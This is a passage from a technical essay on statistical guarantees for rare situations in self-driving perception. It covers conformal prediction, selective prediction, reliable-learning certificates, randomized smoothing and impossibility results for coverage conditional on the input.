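The expected loss on a new exchangeable image is then at most $\alpha$. The correction $(1-\alpha)/n$ allows for the worst case, in which the new image's loss is 1. The average loss over all $n+1$ images would then be $(n\hat R + 1)/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$ exactly when $\hat R$ satisfies the condition above. In the proof, Angelopoulos and colleagues compare $\hat\lambda$ with the setting they would choose if they also knew the new image's labels. That setting treats all $n+1$ images alike, so by exchangeability the expected loss on the new one is at most $\alpha$. Because $\hat\lambda$ is never smaller than that setting, it keeps at least as many boxes, and its loss is no higher. With 999 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average miss rate on those images must be at most 9.91%.

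The theorem also assumes that the loss falls to zero when $\lambda$ is large enough, but a detector may have no such setting. If the network proposes no box around an overturned lorry, lowering the threshold does not produce one. If the network misses more objects in this way than the target allows, no threshold is valid. The bound also applies to an average over images. A miss rate of 10% can mean missing one pedestrian in ten in every crowd, or missing everybody in one image out of ten.

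Both methods need a minimum number of examples. In split conformal prediction, the $k$-th smallest of $n$ scores exists only if $k \le n$:

$$(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n \iff \alpha(n+1) \ge 1 \iff n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 .$$

With fewer examples, the threshold is infinite and every set contains every answer. Conformal risk control has the same minimum, because its allowed average $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$ is negative when $n\alpha < 1-\alpha$. With exactly the minimum number of examples, the threshold for prediction sets is the largest calibration score, so a single wrong label can determine it. The table gives this minimum for prediction sets and the number of examples needed for 95% confidence in the team's own threshold.

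| Tolerated chance of error | Minimum, on average over calibration sets | Minimum, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 |

For a guarantee specifically about overturned lorries in fog, all of these examples must show overturned lorries in fog. A promise of 1 in 10,000 then requires 9,999 of them, and a manufacturer would probably struggle to find that many.

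### Declining to answer

A planner that receives "lorry, bridge pier or building" can slow down, but it might be designed to act only on single-class answers. The 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers alone. Suppose 20% of images get the full list of classes, which is always right, and the rest get a single class. If overall coverage is 90%, only 87.5% of the single-class answers are right. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for selection rules such as "the top class gets at least 0.8", computing the threshold from only the calibration images that pass the same rule gives the intended coverage among the selected images.

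In selective prediction, the model answers when a confidence value exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and declines otherwise, and the guarantee concerns the error rate among its answers. If the team fixes $\tau$ in advance, the images that the model answers in an i.i.d. test are i.i.d. draws from all the images it would answer, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to them. If the model answers 6,000 of 10,000 test images and gets 6 wrong, the error rate among its answers is below about 0.20% with 95% confidence. If the team picks the best of 35 thresholds on the same test, the correction for multiple candidates raises the bound to 0.29%.

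A model that declines everything makes no errors, so a bound on errors needs a companion bound on how often the model answers. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, published a procedure in June 2026 that gives both at once. Let $A$ be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it declines, and let $L$ be the loss of the answer. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the test images, the procedure either reports that it found no valid setting or returns one with

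$$\frac{E[A L]}{E[A]} \le \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[A] \ge \pi_{\min} .$$

The first quantity is hard to bound directly because it is a ratio whose denominator is also unknown. Yu and Liu avoid the division by noting that the ratio is at most $\alpha$ exactly when $E[A(L-\alpha)] \le 0$. For every candidate setting, they compute an upper bound on this mean and a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the acceptance rate $E[A]$. The upper bound uses the observed variance, which makes it tighter than Hoeffding's. They keep the settings that pass both tests and choose the one with the best guaranteed utility, which weighs the value of answers against the penalty for declining. The bounds hold for all candidates simultaneously, so they remain valid after this choice.

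Yu and Liu tested the procedure on ImageNet, where an answer is a set of classes, with 33,000 test images, a tolerated error of 5% and a required acceptance rate of 1%. The highest acceptance rate it could certify was 27.5% for ResNet-50 and 82.9% for the larger ResNet-152. The simplest version based on Hoeffding's inequality certified nothing. An improved Hoeffding version reached the same maximum rates but certified fewer settings, 7 against 21 for ResNet-50. On ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, the Hoeffding version did better, although they had fewer images there than their theorem requires.

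These error levels are far too high for a vehicle. With the ImageNet settings and a target of 1 in 10,000, the formula requires about 250,000 answered images even if every answer is right. The guarantee is also an average, so a detector can satisfy it while confidently labelling every overturned lorry "bridge". Declining to answer is useful only if the vehicle can do something safe without an answer. On a motorway it might brake, which has its own risks, or hand control to a driver who needs several seconds to take over.

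### A warning system calibrated on unsafe episodes

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. They wanted to use only a few dozen examples of unsafe episodes to guarantee that the system misses at most, say, 5% of such episodes.

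Their system uses Trajectron++, an existing program that predicts how road users will move. From the prediction it computes a distance to the other road user, weighted so that objects ahead count as closer than objects to the side. An episode is unsafe if the true distance later falls below a threshold, so it need not involve a crash. For calibration, Luo and colleagues collect the predicted distances in unsafe episodes only. The system then warns unless the new predicted distance is larger than nearly all of those. If $m$ is the number of unsafe calibration episodes and $\epsilon$ the setting of the rule, the chance of missing a new unsafe episode is at most

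$$\epsilon + \frac{1}{m+1} .$$

With 30 episodes and a target of 5%, the system warns unless the new distance exceeds the distances from all 30. By the rank argument, the new distance is that large in 1 of 31 unsafe episodes, or 3.2%.

The calibration uses only unsafe episodes, so the share of safe ones does not matter. A team can therefore search deliberately for unsafe episodes, which makes the approach attractive for rare situations. The guarantee still requires the episodes the team finds to be exchangeable with those that drivers will meet.

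The experiments used two public collections of recorded drives. nuScenes has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft set has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Luo and colleagues picked one trajectory at random from each scene, split the trajectories randomly into calibration and test data, and repeated this 100 times. With 50 to 70 unsafe calibration episodes from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft, the average miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting. False alarms on nuScenes were well below 1% of safe episodes. The trajectories came with the data, so if a car was missing from them, a failure to warn about it could not be counted as a miss.

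In a second experiment, on a robot that picks up objects, Luo and colleagues replaced the predictions with random noise. The miss rate still met the bound, but the system gave false alarms in 90% to 95% of safe cases. Too few examples also lead to many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that a system that relies only on the order of the predicted distances, and guarantees a miss rate of $\epsilon$ from $m$ unsafe episodes, must give false alarms in at least $1-(m+1)\epsilon$ of safe episodes. For 50 unsafe episodes and a target miss rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 95%.

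The paper also compares its method with a standard bound on the error rate and concludes that the standard approach needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, against $1/\epsilon$ for its own. The comparison overstates the advantage because it uses Hoeffding's inequality. Showing a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, from tests without a miss, requires 600 unsafe episodes with Hoeffding's inequality but only 59 with the exact binomial calculation. The conformal method needs at least 19. The exact calculation needs about three times as many because its guarantee applies to the actual threshold, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over all the thresholds that the team might have ended up with.

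Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers each unsafe episode separately and allows failures to cluster. They argue that this matters little to individual drivers, since collisions are rare and most drivers will have at most one. They concede that a company with a large fleet has more reason to worry.

This is partly right, since somebody who will meet exactly one unsafe episode has the same chance of a missed warning whether or not other drivers' warnings fail at the same moment. But the 5% limit on that chance holds only on average over calibration sets. The manufacturer uses one calibration set to choose the threshold for all drivers, so every driver's miss rate depends on that set. With 30 episodes and the rule above, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for 21% of calibration sets and exceeds 10% for 4%.

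The premise that drivers rarely meet a second case is even weaker, because it concerns collisions, while the guarantee covers episodes in which somebody comes too close. The nuScenes scenes last 5.3 hours in total and contain at least 50 unsafe episodes. If they are typical, a driver meets nine or more such episodes an hour, and a 5% miss rate means a missed warning about every two hours. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for $m$ new i.i.d. cases with a shared threshold, the chance that all of them succeed is at least $(1-\alpha)^m$ and approaches this bound as the calibration set grows. For 14 episodes at a 5% miss rate, this bound is 49%. To keep the chance of any miss in 100 episodes below 5%, the team would need a miss rate of about 1 in 2,000 per episode, and so about 1,950 unsafe calibration episodes instead of 19.

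Correlation also matters to an individual driver who meets many unsafe episodes. The situations met by someone who passes the same badly lit junction every evening are not a random sample of all drivers' situations. If the predictor fails at that junction, it may fail there night after night, even while its average failure rate over all drivers stays below 5%.

The expected number of missed warnings across the fleet is still bounded, because expected values add up even if the failures are related. But the company cannot tell from the guarantee whether the misses will be spread over a year or all happen on one foggy morning. Luo and colleagues suggest insurance against this. As evidence that failures were not strongly correlated in their data, they also report that the variance of the miss rate across the 100 splits was at most 0.0024. That is a standard deviation of up to 4.9 percentage points,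 for target rates between 2% and 10%. More importantly, they took one trajectory per scene and shuffled them all, which removes most of the correlation that a fleet would encounter on the road. To test for that correlation, they would have had to keep together the episodes from each drive, or from each day's weather.

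## What particular training examples prove about a new image

The guarantees described so far require the new image to come from the same source as the test or calibration images. An older kind of argument uses particular labelled examples to establish the label of one new input, and it holds wherever that input came from. It instead requires an assumption about the true labels, for instance that they follow a rule of a known form.

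### When every rule that fits the examples agrees

Suppose a car has to decide whether it can drive over an object on the road, and its engineers assume that only height matters, so objects below some threshold are harmless and taller ones are dangerous. They don't know the threshold. In their trials, an 8 cm object does no damage and a 15 cm object does. Every threshold that fits both trials lies between 8 and 15 cm, so a 20 cm object must be dangerous, and so must a 3-metre one, although nobody has tried either. The trials don't determine whether a 12 cm object is dangerous, because it is below some of the remaining thresholds and above others.

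Reliable learning extends this reasoning to any class of models. The learner considers every model in the class that fits all the training examples, and guarantees a label for a new input only if all these models give it that label. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) calls the set of inputs on which the models agree the agreement region. A guaranteed label is correct because the true rule belongs to the class and fits the examples, so it is one of the models that agree. No learner can guarantee a label outside this region, because at least two models that fit all the examples disagree there, and either could be the true rule.

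The source of the inputs affects only how often the learner can answer. If the heights of $n$ trial objects and the new object are i.i.d., the new one falls into the gap only if it is the tallest harmless object or the shortest dangerous one among all $n+1$. By the rank argument behind conformal prediction, the chance of this is at most $2/(n+1)$, or 0.2% after 999 trials. On a road with unusual debris, objects may fall into the gap far more often, but the answers the learner guarantees are still right.

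This is close to the SafeTRANS roadmap's goal of getting from one data point to infinitely many, but it depends entirely on the assumed rule. An empty cardboard box can be 40 cm tall and harmless, so a rule based on height alone is wrong, and trials without cardboard boxes would never reveal the mistake.

### How short the proof can be

An engineer needs only one training example, the 15 cm object, to prove that the 20 cm object is dangerous. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) call such a subset of the training data a certificate and work out how large it has to be.

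Take a classifier that computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of $d$ measurements and outputs "dangerous" if the sum is positive. Reverse the sign of every harmless example, so that each example $z_i$ satisfies $w \cdot z_i \ge 0$ for every choice of weights that fits the data. If the new input is a combination $x = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i$ with no negative $\alpha_i$, then

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i \alpha_i\, (w \cdot z_i) \ge 0$$

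for all of these weights, so they all label it dangerous. A theorem of Carathéodory shows that $d$ examples are always enough for such a combination. With ten measurements and a million training examples, ten examples prove the label, and a person could check the proof by hand.

Other classes need long certificates. If exactly one of $n$ junctions has a defect, proving that the last junction has it takes $n-1$ examples, one for each of the others.

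Training labels are sometimes wrong, so Blum and colleagues allow for up to $b$ corrupted examples. Every model that makes at most $b$ mistakes on a certificate must then give the new image the same label. Such a certificate can be built by combining $b+1$ ordinary certificates that share no examples. The true rule contradicts at most $b$ of the labels, so it agrees with every label in at least one of the ordinary certificates, and that certificate determines the new image's label. For ten measurements and up to ten wrong labels, this takes 110 examples. Any certificate needs at least $b+1$ examples, because $b$ or fewer could all be mislabeled.

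How much data a team must collect before a certificate exists depends on the input $x$. Among all models in the class that mislabel $x$, find the one that differs from the truth on the smallest share of inputs from the training source. Blum and colleagues call this share the certificate coefficient $\varepsilon_x$, and prove that with confidence $1-\delta$ a sample of size

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{b + D\ln(1/\varepsilon_x) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_x}\right)$$

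is enough. Here $D$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels.

This part of the theory is the most useful for rare situations because $x$ can be arbitrarily rare, or even impossible, under the training source. What the training examples prove about $x$ depends on whether a model that is wrong about $x$ must also be wrong about many ordinary inputs. A threshold that classifies a 3-metre object as harmless would also classify nearly every dangerous object in the trials as harmless, so a few trials rule it out.

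An overturned lorry in fog is different if the class contains a network that is wrong only about overturned lorries in fog. That network fits every training set without such a lorry, and even a million random road images may contain none. Wrong labels make the network harder to rule out, because it must then make more than $b$ mistakes on the training images, and it makes about $\varepsilon_x m$. If 1 label in 1,000 may be wrong, then $b$ is $m/1000$, and $\varepsilon_x$ has to exceed 1 in 1,000 however many images the team collects.

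### Why neural networks leave almost nothing certain

Real networks are flexible enough to make the problem general. If we label the new image of the lorry "bridge", add it to the training images and train again, a large network can usually fit all of them. It can do the same with the label "lorry". Both networks fit the original training data perfectly but disagree about the new image, so the learner has to abstain. The agreement region shrinks to the training images and any images so close to a training image that no network in the class can give the two different labels.

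*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) therefore calls the original definition vacuous for highly flexible classes and proposes adding a measure of complexity. In the height example, this could be the number of times the label changes as height increases, without assuming a single threshold. Suppose trials at 2, 4 and 8 cm were harmless and trials at 15, 20 and 30 cm were dangerous. The simplest rule that fits these trials changes the label once and classifies a 25 cm object as dangerous. Any rule that fits them but classifies that object as harmless must change the label at least three times. The learner can then output "dangerous, provided that the true rule changes the label fewer than three times".

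This form of guarantee is transparent because the assumption appears next to the answer. For camera images, though, nobody knows the complexity of the true rule that separates lorries from bridges, under any measure. The guarantee is also hard to compute, because the general method has to search for the simplest rival model for every new input. Blum and Saless compare this to retraining the classifier each time.

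### Distances between classes

A weaker assumption is that images of different classes are never very similar. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call classes $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. If an engineer knew $r$, a single labelled image would determine the label of every real image less than $2r$ away from it, whatever model the car uses.

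Yang and colleagues measured the distances between training images of different classes in four public image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, which is 54 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. It was 0.737 for handwritten digits, 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet and 0.094 for house numbers photographed from the street. For the last two figures, they had to remove a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

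These numbers are upper limits on the true separation, because additional images can reduce the smallest distance found but cannot increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the underlying distribution from their measurements. The neighbourhoods are also nearly empty, since a new image within 0.212 of a training image must match it to within 54 steps in every colour value. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels usually changes some values at sharp edges by more than that. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a related problem in which an image can lie closer to another class than to the rest of its own, even when the classes are well separated.

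None of the four collections shows road scenes, and nobody appears to have established a separation for such scenes. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) bases part of a safety argument on $r$-separation. It conjectures that such a distance exists whenever the inputs have a physical meaning, and notes that the distance varies between applications and has to be estimated.

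For a detector, the distance is probably tiny. If a pedestrian in dark clothes at night changes the affected pixels by 2 brightness steps compared with the empty road, the images with and without the pedestrian are 0.008 apart. A labelled image of the empty road could then prove that the road is empty only in images closer to it than that. A pedestrian far enough away changes the image by less than the camera's noise, which leaves no useful separation.

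### Proving that the output stays the same

Researchers can prove more about the model than about the world. A robustness certificate guarantees that a model's output doesn't change when the input changes by less than some radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one for any classifier, however large. The method adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and outputs the most common class. If this class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, the output stays the same for every change of length less than

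$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components.

The two-class case shows why. Suppose the classifier returns "lorry" for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and the image then moves by $\delta$. In the worst case, all the classifier's "not lorry" answers lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. The share of "lorry" answers then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

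With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$. A camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 6.2 million colour values. If the change is the same size in all of them, the radius allows

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{6{,}220{,}800}} \approx 0.00047$$

per value, or about an eighth of one brightness step. Brightening the whole image by a single step is a change of length 9.8, more than eight times the radius. So is camera noise with a standard deviation of one step, which means that a second photograph of the same motionless scene could already be outside the certificate. A concentrated change can be much larger: the same radius covers turning one colour value from black to full brightness.

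Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise, so $\sigma$ and the radius can grow with resolution. This helps with large objects, but a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels disappears in the noise first.

Even a large radius would not guarantee that the output is correct. Balcan and colleagues point out that a function that always gives the same answer is certifiably robust everywhere. A network that confidently calls the overturned lorry a bridge gets a certificate for "bridge". On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 1.0 labelled 57% of the images correctly, and 37% were both correctly labelled and certified at that radius, but computing such figures requires the true labels.

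A robustness certificate proves correctness if the image has a verified label and all real images within the radius belong to the same class. This proof combines the certificate with the distance argument, and it covers only images very close to labelled ones.

The computation is also slow. It usually takes tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Their method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and was up to 494 times faster on small devices.

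### Certificates for detectors

Noise can change the number of boxes a detector reports, so there is no single class to hold constant. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore takes the median of each box coordinate over 2,000 noisy copies of the image. At the paper's noise level of 0.25, a change of length 0.36 to the image can move the median no further than the 7.5th or 92.5th percentile of the original coordinates. A detection is certified if its class cannot change and even the worst box within those limits sufficiently overlaps the true box.

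The detector YOLOv3 had an average precision (a score that combines misses and false alarms) of 48.7% on everyday photographs. Smoothing lowered it to 31.9%, and the certified score, which counts only what the proof covers, was 4.2%. The smoothed detector was probably much more robust than that score suggests, since an attack reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%.

Progress since then has been slow. In July 2026, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues wrote in *LipSSD* that certified defences for detection were still at an early stage, and that formal verification was not yet applicable to large detectors. One of their examples is a certified runway detector that works on crops of 128 by 128 pixels. In their own detector, they limit how strongly most layers can react to a change in the input. On KITTI, a public collection of street scenes, this raised the average precision of one detector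 under attack from 35.1% to 69.0%, but lowered it by four points on unaltered images. They measured the gain against a particular attack and don't present it as a certificate.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly small detection task from the annual competition for programs that prove properties of neural networks. The task uses a much reduced YOLO network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. A full camera image has 767 times as many pixels. The property to prove is that the network still finds the object with at least one box after any small change to the image.

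*ObjectSeeker* (2022) provides a certificate that is easier to relate to driving. It proves that the detector will still report a given real object whatever pattern an attacker puts on a patch of limited size. However, a person has to mark the object before the certificate can be computed, so it applies to labelled test images and can't cover a lorry that the detector has overlooked in a new image.

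### What single rare examples do for accuracy

One training image proves very little about new images, but it may matter a great deal for classifying them correctly. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation for why successful networks memorise even odd-looking examples. Feldman defines a learning algorithm as memorising an example's label if the trained model gives the example that label but probably wouldn't have done so without the example in its training set.

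When driving data has a long tail of rare situations, near-optimal accuracy can require memorising every training example that is the only one of its kind. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each making up one image in a million, and a developer trains on a million random images. About 3,700 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and together they account for 0.37% of all driving images. If nothing else in the data reveals the right answer for them, an algorithm that ignores single examples gets most of that 0.37% wrong, while one that memorises them has a chance of recognising the next image of the same kind. Some single examples will be oddities that the algorithm cannot distinguish from the rest, but memorising these does little harm to accuracy because they never recur.

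Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this in 2020 by training many copies of a network on random subsets of the same images, which let them estimate how much each training image affected the network's output for that image and for each test image. Sometimes one unusual training image largely determined whether the network recognised a similar test image. Leaving out memorised images also lowered test accuracy more than leaving out the same number at random.

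A more recent experiment, reported in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), directly suppressed memorisation in an image network trained on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few examples. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while the effect on larger classes was mixed. This fits Feldman's theory, although such a strong intervention may also hinder the learning of small classes in other ways. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is still unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical data sets.

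*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further and suggests that memorised examples can help with combinations absent from the training data. A detector that has memorised one overturned lorry in sunshine, and has seen many upright ones in fog, might then recognise an overturned lorry in fog. This might improve accuracy, but nobody can compute from the two kinds of example whether it will work for a given image.

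Memorisation also preserves mistakes. *SoK* (2023), an overview of the field, notes that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones look alike during training because the network memorises both. If an annotator labels the only overturned lorry in the training set "bridge", the network will probably learn that label. An engineer who allows for even one wrong label therefore needs at least two examples for a certificate, though Feldman's argument still supports learning from a single one.

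## Proved limits: single inputs, unseen situations and changed conditions

A certificate for a single image requires an assumption about the true labels. Conformal prediction needs no such assumption, but it guarantees coverage only on average across inputs. Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, that any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, returns useless prediction sets.

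### Coverage at every input

Suppose a method takes $n$ labelled examples and a new input $x$, and returns a set $C(x)$ that contains the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at every $x$, for every possible distribution. Suppose also that no single input has a positive probability. Then, as Angelopoulos and colleagues state the theorem,

$$P\{y \in C(x)\} \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every answer } y .$$

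With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, each class is in the set at least 90% of the time, even if it is clearly wrong for the image, so the set contains at least nine classes on average. A program that ignores the image could do as well by returning all ten classes 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. When the program predicts a range for a distance instead, the expected length of the range is infinite.

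The theorem also rules out a method that returns short sets on easy roads and long ones only where the distribution is difficult, because any method whose guarantee holds for every distribution returns useless sets for all distributions, including the easy ones.

The proof is short. Let $x$ be an image of an overturned lorry and $y$ the answer "bicycle". Imagine a second world in which examples come from the usual source with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the camera records exactly the image $x$ and the true answer is "bicycle". The promise also holds in this second world, so the set for $x$ must contain "bicycle" there with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But a sample of $n$ examples from the second world includes the altered one with probability at most $n\varepsilon$. For a million examples and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a trillion, that is one in a million.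 Otherwise the sample is just like one from the real world, and the method has to treat it in the same way. In the real world, therefore,

$$P\{\text{bicycle} \in C(x)\} \ge 1-\alpha-n\varepsilon ,$$

and the last term vanishes because $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes.

A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so a single image can have a positive probability $p$. This hardly helps, because changing that image's label gives the bound $1-\alpha-np$ by the same argument, and $np$ is practically zero for a full camera image.

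*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, August 2026) derived the result from the classical theory of statistical tests. A prediction set amounts to a series of tests, one for each candidate answer. Each test checks whether the examples, together with the new input and the candidate answer, could have come from a distribution that the guarantee covers. The prediction set contains every answer that is not rejected. Coverage of $1-\alpha$ means that the test rejects the true answer with probability at most $\alpha$.

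For the sets to be small, the test must also be good at rejecting wrong answers, such as a label drawn at random from all $K$ classes. However, the guarantee also covers a distribution in which the label at $x$ is drawn this way and everything else is unchanged. Since $x$ has probability zero, this distribution produces the same examples as the real one. A theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and attributed to Le Cam limits the probability that the test rejects the random label to at most $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between the two cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any one event. Here it is zero, so the test rejects a random label with probability at most $\alpha$, and the set contains at least $(1-\alpha)K$ classes on average.

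### Every region above a given size

Coverage at every input may be more than a passenger needs. Barber and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee, coverage of $1-\alpha$ within every region that contains at least a share $\delta$ of inputs. The regions don't have to be named in advance, so they would include situations that nobody has thought of.

An easy way to meet this guarantee is to require average coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$ instead of $1-\alpha$. The error rate in any region with a share of $\delta$ or more is then at most $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$, by the $e/q$ rule for test sets.

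For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$, the average coverage has to be 99.999%. Conformal prediction then needs at least

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\delta} - 1 = 99{,}999$$

calibration examples. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, about 100 of these examples are wrong, and with the threshold at the largest score the sets have to be large enough to contain nearly all the wrong labels as well.

High coverage is more practical for numerical estimates. If the errors of a distance estimate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a range with 90% coverage extends 1.6 metres to either side, and one with 99.999% coverage extends 4.4 metres, which a planner could still use. Real errors probably have heavier tails, though, because a sensor that locks on to the wrong object may be off by 50 metres.

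Barber and colleagues proved that no other method does much better than the easy way. In the distance example, their theorem implies that the margin must average at least 4.3 metres to either side. This is because a region can be any collection of images. The proof replaces the source with a fixed list of examples drawn from it, so long that a sample of $n$ almost never contains the same entry twice. Samples from the list can't be told apart from samples from the original source, so the method's guarantee must hold for the list too. Each image in the list has only one recorded answer, and the images whose answers happen to be unusual form a region. A method that covers all regions must therefore cover unusual answers, even where nothing in the image indicates them.

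An overturned lorry in fog, which appears in one image in a million, is too rare for a guarantee with $\delta$ = 1/10,000 to cover. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million raises the minimum number of calibration examples to about ten million. An engineer who instead names the situation and collects representative images of it needs only nine for the same 90% guarantee.

Restricting the shape of the regions helps only if the inputs have few measurements relative to $n$. Barber and colleagues consider regions made up of all inputs within some distance of a central one, such as all patients similar to a given patient. With $d$ measurements, the VC dimension of such regions is $d+1$. If it is at least $2n+2$, a method whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data can again do little better than the easy way. This is no obstacle with ten measurements, such as visibility, brightness and speed,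 but a whole camera image has 6.2 million colour values, so the limit applies until $n$ exceeds about 3.1 million.

### Situations named in advance

If the engineer divides the inputs into separate groups beforehand, Mondrian conformal prediction can set a threshold for each group from that group's calibration examples alone. The rank argument then applies within each group.

A guarantee for each group requires the vehicle to identify which group a new image belongs to. Sensors can measure fog and darkness, but whether the image shows an overturned lorry is what the prediction set is meant to help determine. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a way round this for groups defined by the true answer. The program compares the candidate answer "overturned lorry" only with calibration images of overturned lorries, and does the same for every other candidate, such as "bridge". Among images that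 really show an overturned lorry, at least 90% of the sets will then include that answer. With fewer than nine such calibration images, the threshold is infinite and "overturned lorry" appears in every set, even when the road is clear and empty. The guarantee still holds, but a planner that slowed down whenever the set included "overturned lorry" would never drive at normal speed.

Naming a situation does not help without more images of it, as a small change to the proof of the impossibility theorem shows. Suppose a group makes up a share $q$ of all images, and the labels of all its images are changed to "bicycle". A random sample of $n$ examples includes an image from the group, and so reveals the change, with probability at most $nq$. A method that guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha$ in this group for every distribution must therefore include "bicycle" in at least a fraction $1-\alpha-nq$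 of its prediction sets for the group. For overturned lorries in fog and 100,000 random images, $nq$ is 0.1, so at 90% coverage at least 80% of the sets contain "bicycle". The same holds for any other wrong label.

Groups often overlap, since an image can be both foggy and dark. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle this by letting the threshold depend on the input, for instance as a base value plus one amount for fog and another for darkness. They choose the amounts by quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile of the scores where ordinary regression fits their mean. If there are $|\mathcal{G}|$ groups, the coverage in each group $G$ satisfies

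$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\{Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G\} \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)} .$$

The left-hand side holds however rare the group is. The right-hand side limits how much larger than necessary the sets may be. With ten groups, one of which makes up one image in a million, it takes about a billion random images for the formula to guarantee that coverage in that group is within one percentage point of the target. With 100,000 images, the right-hand side gives no limit, and the method may meet the guarantee by returning every class.

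Deliberately collecting more images of overturned lorries helps when the groups are separate. When groups overlap, the extra images taken in fog also count towards the fog group, so the guarantee for fog then applies to a set of images in which overturned lorries are far more common than in real fog.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows overlapping groups that depend on both the input and the true answer, such as "foggy images that really show a lorry". Its guarantee applies to the team's own calibration set, and the margin of error is divided by the group's share of the data. With a 90% target and 95% confidence, getting just one of the margin's three terms within five percentage points takes about 28 million examples for a group with a 1% share. The number grows with the inverse square of the share, so a one-in-a-million group needs about three quadrillion. These numbers reflect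 a weakness of the bound more than the difficulty of assessing rare groups, because a separate test with a few dozen representative images from the group gives a useful limit.

### Classes of conditions

Gibbs and colleagues also go beyond groups. Coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$ at every input if and only if

$$E\big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\big] = 0$$

for every function $f$, where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. One can think of $f$ as a change in the mix of inputs: where $f$ is large, the new mix has more of those inputs. Requiring the equation only for a constant $f$ gives ordinary average coverage, and requiring it for all functions is impossible. In between, the engineer chooses a class of functions, and the method guarantees coverage under every mix that the class can describe. The class might contain all mixes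 in which the frequency of an image rises or falls in proportion to the density of the fog. For classes too rich for an exact guarantee, the method instead estimates how far coverage deviates from the target.

Choosing the class is the hard part. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that engineers typically do not know the right class. In its comparisons on artificially corrupted photographs and wildlife-camera pictures, the right class was hard to define, so the experimenters used a general-purpose one instead.

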